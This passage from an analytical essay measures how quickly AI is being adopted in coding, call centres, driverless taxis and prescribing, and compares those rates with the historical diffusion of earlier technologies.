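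Narayanan and Kapoor go further and predict that people will keep the other work even as AI improves. They argue that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it, so the valuable decisions are the ones still left to people. That would explain why human judgement stays valuable, but not why it must stay a large share of the work. According to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), Anthropic said Claude was already leading about a quarter of its research and development in September 2026. If the odds of Claude leading a piece of work grew as fast as the odds for Google's code, Claude would lead 90 percent of the work in early 2028. At the pace of the American cotton picker, it would reach 90 percent in 2038. A few more years of the same measurement should show which view is right.

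How much AI can speed up a redesign probably depends on how much is already settled. When a company rewrites a working program in another programming language, the old program already defines most of what the new one must do, AI can test the new one against it, and nobody outside the company has to agree. An insurer that wants to change how garages agree to repairs has no finished version to copy, so AI would probably speed up its redesign less.

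Job losses have been small so far. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that American employment in software engineering is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. As with the weavers, employment figures cannot show the share of the work done by machines, because customers buy more software when it gets cheaper.

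### Call centres

Call centres seem ideal for automation because the work is already done by phone and needs no machinery on site. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a person and forecasts a few cents with an AI agent.

Call center employment has started to fall, but slowly. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 report from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts global headcount 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest one. The decline began in rich countries, around the time companies started using AI chatbots.

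If the number of calls had stayed the same and AI had caused the whole decline, people's share of the work would have fallen by about 2.2 percent a year, only a little faster than Jones and Tonetti's 1.7 percent for American business. But call centres had been growing for more than a decade. If their headcount would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year, the rate rises to about 5 percent. At that rate, machines would take about 40 years to go from doing 20 percent of the work to 90 percent, though a constant rate is a poor assumption because the decline is getting steeper.

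American figures are similar. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, reports that the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 by April 2026. It also quotes a consultancy that thinks the true decline is closer to 10 percent.

In the Philippines, however, contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7 percent to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This is compatible with Revelio Labs' global figure, because companies can move calls from expensive countries to cheap ones while needing fewer workers overall. The Philippine count also includes other office services, and it ends before the steepest part of the global decline.

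Nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, the call center industry had lost only about one job in twenty despite strong reasons to automate, which supports forecasts of slow adoption. But employment went from growth to a deepening decline within about a year of the technology's arrival, which supports forecasts of fast adoption. Employers may also be waiting for better AI. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* describes companies that dismissed workers and soon hired them back, and concludes that the technology was not yet good enough. If so, the adoption lag for most calls has not begun, and the small number of jobs lost so far is little evidence of how long it will be.

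### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers without a human driver. It operated in 14 cities in September 2026 (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

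California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 1.53 million Waymo rides there in September, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But rides fell in the summer, when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, and the September rate was only about 8 percent above April's.

The share of work done by machines depends on what one counts. On a Waymo ride, the machine does nearly all the driving. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times between July and September, about 4 times for every 100 rides. If each problem took five minutes, fewer than 20 people on eight-hour shifts could have handled them all. At 20 rides per shift, the same rides would have needed about 2,200 taxi drivers. Waymo would need more remote staff to cover busy periods, and other workers clean and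 repair the cars. But like the Postal Service, Waymo can send exceptions to a central office, so it can remove drivers before the cars can handle every problem themselves. Progress on the exceptions seems to have paused, since the cars needed help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters.

Waymo's passengers travelled about 17 million miles in California in the third quarter, which is about 0.02 percent of the state's driving, since Californians drive roughly 300 billion miles a year. If the ratio of driverless to human-driven miles kept growing by 50 percent a year, driverless cars would do 10 percent of California's driving in about 2042 and 90 percent about 11 years later. These dates aren't reliable forecasts, because most driving is unpaid and other companies are also building driverless cars, but they show that even fast growth takes a long time to matter when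 it starts from a very small share.

Equipment explains some of the delay. Waymo can copy its software to a new city in minutes, but it then needs cars, depots and a regulator's approval. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and about 50 to 500 in each of eight other areas. Waymo may also build up its fleet before the customers arrive. In the third quarter, 48 percent of its miles in California were driven without a passenger.

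### Prescribing

Automation has gone least far in medicine. Utah lets one company's AI system renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. The system handles only renewals, and only in one state, so prescribing does not yet count as partially automated.

How quickly such systems take on more work will depend partly on how regulators relax supervision. Suppose a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then check only a weekly sample. A system that treated 100 patients a week would reach the last stage in five weeks. If the rules instead required a set number of years, treating more patients would not get it there sooner.

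Riskier medicines would require more patients. If none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, by the statisticians' rule that the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. To show that serious harm affects fewer than 1 patient in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 patients with no serious harm among them. A popular system could treat that many in months, but harm that takes years to appear would not show up in that time.

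Doctors have reason to be careful about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project replies that doctors could ask a chatbot directly, so they did not wait for hospitals to buy such tools. Chatbots can spread advice very quickly this way, but they can't gain the right to prescribe unless the rules change.

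### What would count as a break with the past

One fast case would not show that AI is adopted faster than earlier machines. In the starting estimate based on Grübler's cases, one technique in ten goes from 10 to 90 percent adoption in under ten years, so some AI applications should be that fast even if AI is an ordinary technology. Fast adoption in three unrelated fields that a forecaster chose in advance would be stronger evidence, because under the old pattern the chance of AI taking over all three within ten years would be about 1 in 1,000. Adoption has to be measured as AI's share of the work done across a whole industry.

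Researchers can test for faster adoption before a field finishes automating. A 10–90 lag of ten years means the odds (the machine share divided by the human share) grow by about 55 percent a year. If the odds grow faster than that for several years while the machine share is between 10 and 90 percent, the field is on course for a lag of less than ten years, although it may still slow down near the end.

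| Field and measure | Latest machine share | Speed | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New code at Google | 75%, April 2026 | Odds tripled in about six months | Between partial and near-complete |
| New code in JetBrains' survey | 47%, 2026 | No comparable earlier figure | Between partial and near-complete |
| Software engineers' whole job | Perhaps 25% | Unknown | Partial |
| Call centre work worldwide | Unknown | 2 to 5% of human work a year | Early, judging by jobs |
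| Passenger miles in California | 0.02%, autumn 2026 | Rides up 50% in a year | Before partial |
| Prescribing in Utah | Probably very small | Unknown | Before partial |

Only code-writing at a few leading companies clearly passes the speed test, and no whole occupation has yet gone from 10 to 90 percent automated. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably argue that code is the most favourable case, because it needs no physical equipment, few rules restrict it, and the people who build AI are themselves programmers. If software engineering as a whole is still partly automated under those conditions, other occupations should take longer.

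AI Futures Project can reasonably answer that programming is the first field in which AI became good enough, and that adoption there followed almost at once. In 2024, AI could not yet reliably handle most customer calls or prescriptions, so their low shares reflect AI's limits as well as slow adoption. The best way to separate the two would be to measure adoption from the date AI first does each task at a profit, as economic historians did for the cotton picker. So far, programming is the only one of these fields where enough time has passed since that date to compare it with the past. Adoption there has been fast enough that forecasters should give more weight to short lags for digital work that needs nobody else's consent.
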